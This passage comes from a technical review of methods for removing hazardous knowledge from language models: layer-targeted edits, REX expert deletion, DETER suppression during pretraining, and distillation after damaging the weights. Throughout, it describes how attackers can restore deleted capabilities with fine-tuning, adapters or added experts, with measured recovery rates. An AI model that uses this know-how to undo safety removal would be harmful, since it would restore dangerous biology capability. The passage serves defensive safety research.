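To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where its accuracy rose fastest. They then trained the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, updating only the feed-forward parts of those layers and adding loss terms to protect other facts and ordinary text. For comparison, they made the same edits in components located by other methods and in the whole model. They used three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

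Unlike in most other probe tests, they trained the probes on athletes whose facts they had left alone and applied them to the edited ones, so a probe could not learn the forgotten facts from its own training labels. After edits to components located by their effect on the output, the probes still found the true sport almost perfectly in some early layers. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes found it less often than with any other choice of components, and by the last layers they predicted the false sport instead. One weakness is that they used the same kind of probe to select the layers and to judge the result, so both steps would miss a copy of the fact that such probes cannot detect.

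A retraining test gives more independent evidence. Guo and colleagues put LoRA adapters on all the linear parts of the model, trained them on the true sports of half the edited athletes, and tested the model on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% when the edits had targeted output-related components, but only about 20% when they had targeted the lookup layers. If these figures are accuracies, guessing among the three sports would score 33%, and a model that knew about 45% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 63%. The 20% would be below chance, so there is no sign of recovery, and it suggests that the model often still gave the false sport.

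This is the best result in this section against an adapter, but it covers at most 64 facts, all known to the developer in advance. With a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components were edited, so the choice of layer made no measurable difference. The side effects were slight, and edits to the lookup layers affected similar facts a little less than other edits did. Applying the method to hazardous biology would be much harder, because nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts and many of the skills involved are not single facts.

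### Moving knowledge into parts that the developer deletes

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, also separate hazardous knowledge from the rest, but they then delete the weights that hold it. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models. A layer in such a model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them:

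y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ is an expert, gᵢ is its share of the output, and the sum covers only the experts that the router picked.

REX copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does and weakens the originals. It then trains the copies only on hazardous text and the original experts only on ordinary text, while the router learns to send hazardous tokens to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, deletion lowered accuracy on hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed accuracy on general knowledge by less than three points. This is a stronger kind of removal than any change to the values of the remaining weights, because no new component can use weights that are missing from the released file.

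But some of the knowledge remains in the original experts and in components that REX freezes while it moves the knowledge. Jin and colleagues apply light RMU to this remainder, so the last step relies on a method whose effects attackers have often reversed.

They then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning data. Hazardous biology accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3% in the RMU model, close to the original's 83.2%, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX. The smaller rise with REX is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, because the developer reattaches the hazardous experts before fine-tuning and deletes them again before release, along with whatever they absorbed. An attacker starts from the released model, which has no such experts, so everything the model learns from the attacker's data goes into weights that stay.

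The comparison therefore shows that a developer can continue training a model without restoring most of the knowledge to the public version. It does not test reset layers, adapters or readouts. Adding a module is a particularly natural attack here, since an attacker can add new experts to a mixture-of-experts model as easily as the developer removed the old ones. The new experts would have to learn the deleted knowledge from the attacker's data, helped by whatever the other weights retained.

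### Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data before pretraining leaves much less to remove later. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained this way in *Deep Ignorance* come close to the retrained reference, so they should roughly meet the standard at every layer. They resisted long fine-tuning in the original tests, but not at every learning rate in Section 2. Filters also miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones that the model could have used.

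Glarou and Jaggi add active suppression to filtering in their method, DETER. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and pretrained models of 113 million to about one billion parameters. A classifier ranked educational web pages by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked pages, a fifth of all tokens. Ordinary pretraining then ran on the rest. After every 50 steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed pages:

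θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(θ)

where ℓ is the loss on those pages and c makes the step larger than usual (three times as large in the biggest model). This simplified form leaves out the optimizer, which kept separate running averages for the two kinds of step. When the two shared their averages, suppression looked stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the additional effect vanished within the first few steps of an attack.

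To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each finished model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained without filtering. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached this level soonest. The table gives the results for models with one billion parameters. The last two columns show how much each defence raised the loss on correct answers to test questions, compared with no filtering.

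| Defence | Tokens of fine-tuning needed | Multiple of filtering alone | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1.0 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

RMU damaged medical answers the most before the attack, yet the attack needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone. With DETER, it needed over 20 times as much, and DETER harmed biology less than RMU did. DETER's advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 13.5 times at 521 million. Starting the suppression later in pretraining raised the advantage at 521 million parameters to 16 times, but it also widened the gap in loss on biology questions between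 this model and the unfiltered one from 0.70 to 1.02.

Two million tokens is a low obstacle in absolute terms, roughly the text of 15 to 20 books and 0.010% of the pretraining tokens. The measure also covers more than medical knowledge. The unfiltered model was not fine-tuned on research papers, so the others could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. On medical questions, the DETER model still scored lower than the document-filtered model after a much longer attack, but by then it was no better protected than the token-filtered model.

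The factor of 20, like the RepNoise result, has more than one possible explanation. Filtering alone already produces a model close to one that never had the capability, so missing knowledge probably can't explain most of the additional delay. Suppression may have damaged features that medicine shares with other subjects, or it may have left the weights in a state from which medical text is slow to learn. In the second case, a new head or an adapter might train almost as quickly as on a model with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi leave the study of internal representations to future work. An evaluator could start by training the same new component on both models with the same medical data.

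### Damaging the weights and rebuilding by imitation

A developer may discover a hazard only when the model is finished, and pretraining again from scratch is expensive. The developer can instead apply ordinary unlearning, then damage the weights of a copy and train it to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. This resembles an attack that resets layers and retrains the model, but the purpose is to remove a capability rather than recover it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the imitation step, distillation, makes unlearning more robust.

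The idea relies on the same gap between outputs and features that makes unlearning so easy to undo. The copy learns from the unlearned model's outputs and never sees its hidden layers, so knowledge that affects only the hidden layers has no way across. How much of the old knowledge survives then depends on the damage. If the developer replaces each weight matrix W with

(1 − a)W + aN

where N is random, a = 0 keeps everything and a = 1 amounts to training a new model. Values in between need less training but may leave traces of the old features for a new component to find.

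Outputs can also reveal more than the top answer. In the ten-class example in Section 4, the developer reversed the weight vector of class 1. If the scores are converted to probabilities in the usual way, the model gives class 1 a probability of about 4% on images of that class and about 10% on all other images. A copy that learned to imitate both figures would have to recognize images of class 1 to give them the lower probability, and a new head could use this to identify the class. The developer can prevent this by using only retained images to train the copy. This is harder with a language model because harmless and hazardous text overlap.

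The closest comparison is the noise-and-repair method of Siddiqui and colleagues in Section 6, which resisted relearning well but lowered accuracy. Distillation gives the damaged network more to learn from than labels alone, because it supplies a probability for every possible answer. This may reduce the loss of accuracy, but the developer still has to do substantial retraining.

### General knowledge that has to stay

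All of these defences must preserve knowledge closely related to what they remove. A model that is useful for biology must know how viruses replicate and how proteins fold, and an attacker's new component can use both.

The DETER experiments show how hard it is to separate such subjects. In the smallest models, filtering out medical pages and using DETER both raised the loss more on biology abstracts than on medical papers, the intended target. The increase on biology was 1.29 times as large with filtering and 1.11 times as large with DETER. Glarou and Jaggi found better separation in larger models. They also tried suppressing only the medical words within each page, which spared biology somewhat but made the model easier to fine-tune.

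A developer can go further and make a subject harder to learn than it is for a model that never had it, as UNSIR did with the class-mean classifier. If this works by destroying distinctions that related subjects also need, the model gets worse at those subjects. If it works by making the weights hard to train, an attacker may avoid the difficulty by training an added component while those weights stay frozen. A defence that removes everything specific to the hazard and keeps the rest therefore still leaves a model that knows general biology, and the attacker has to supply the missing part as training data.
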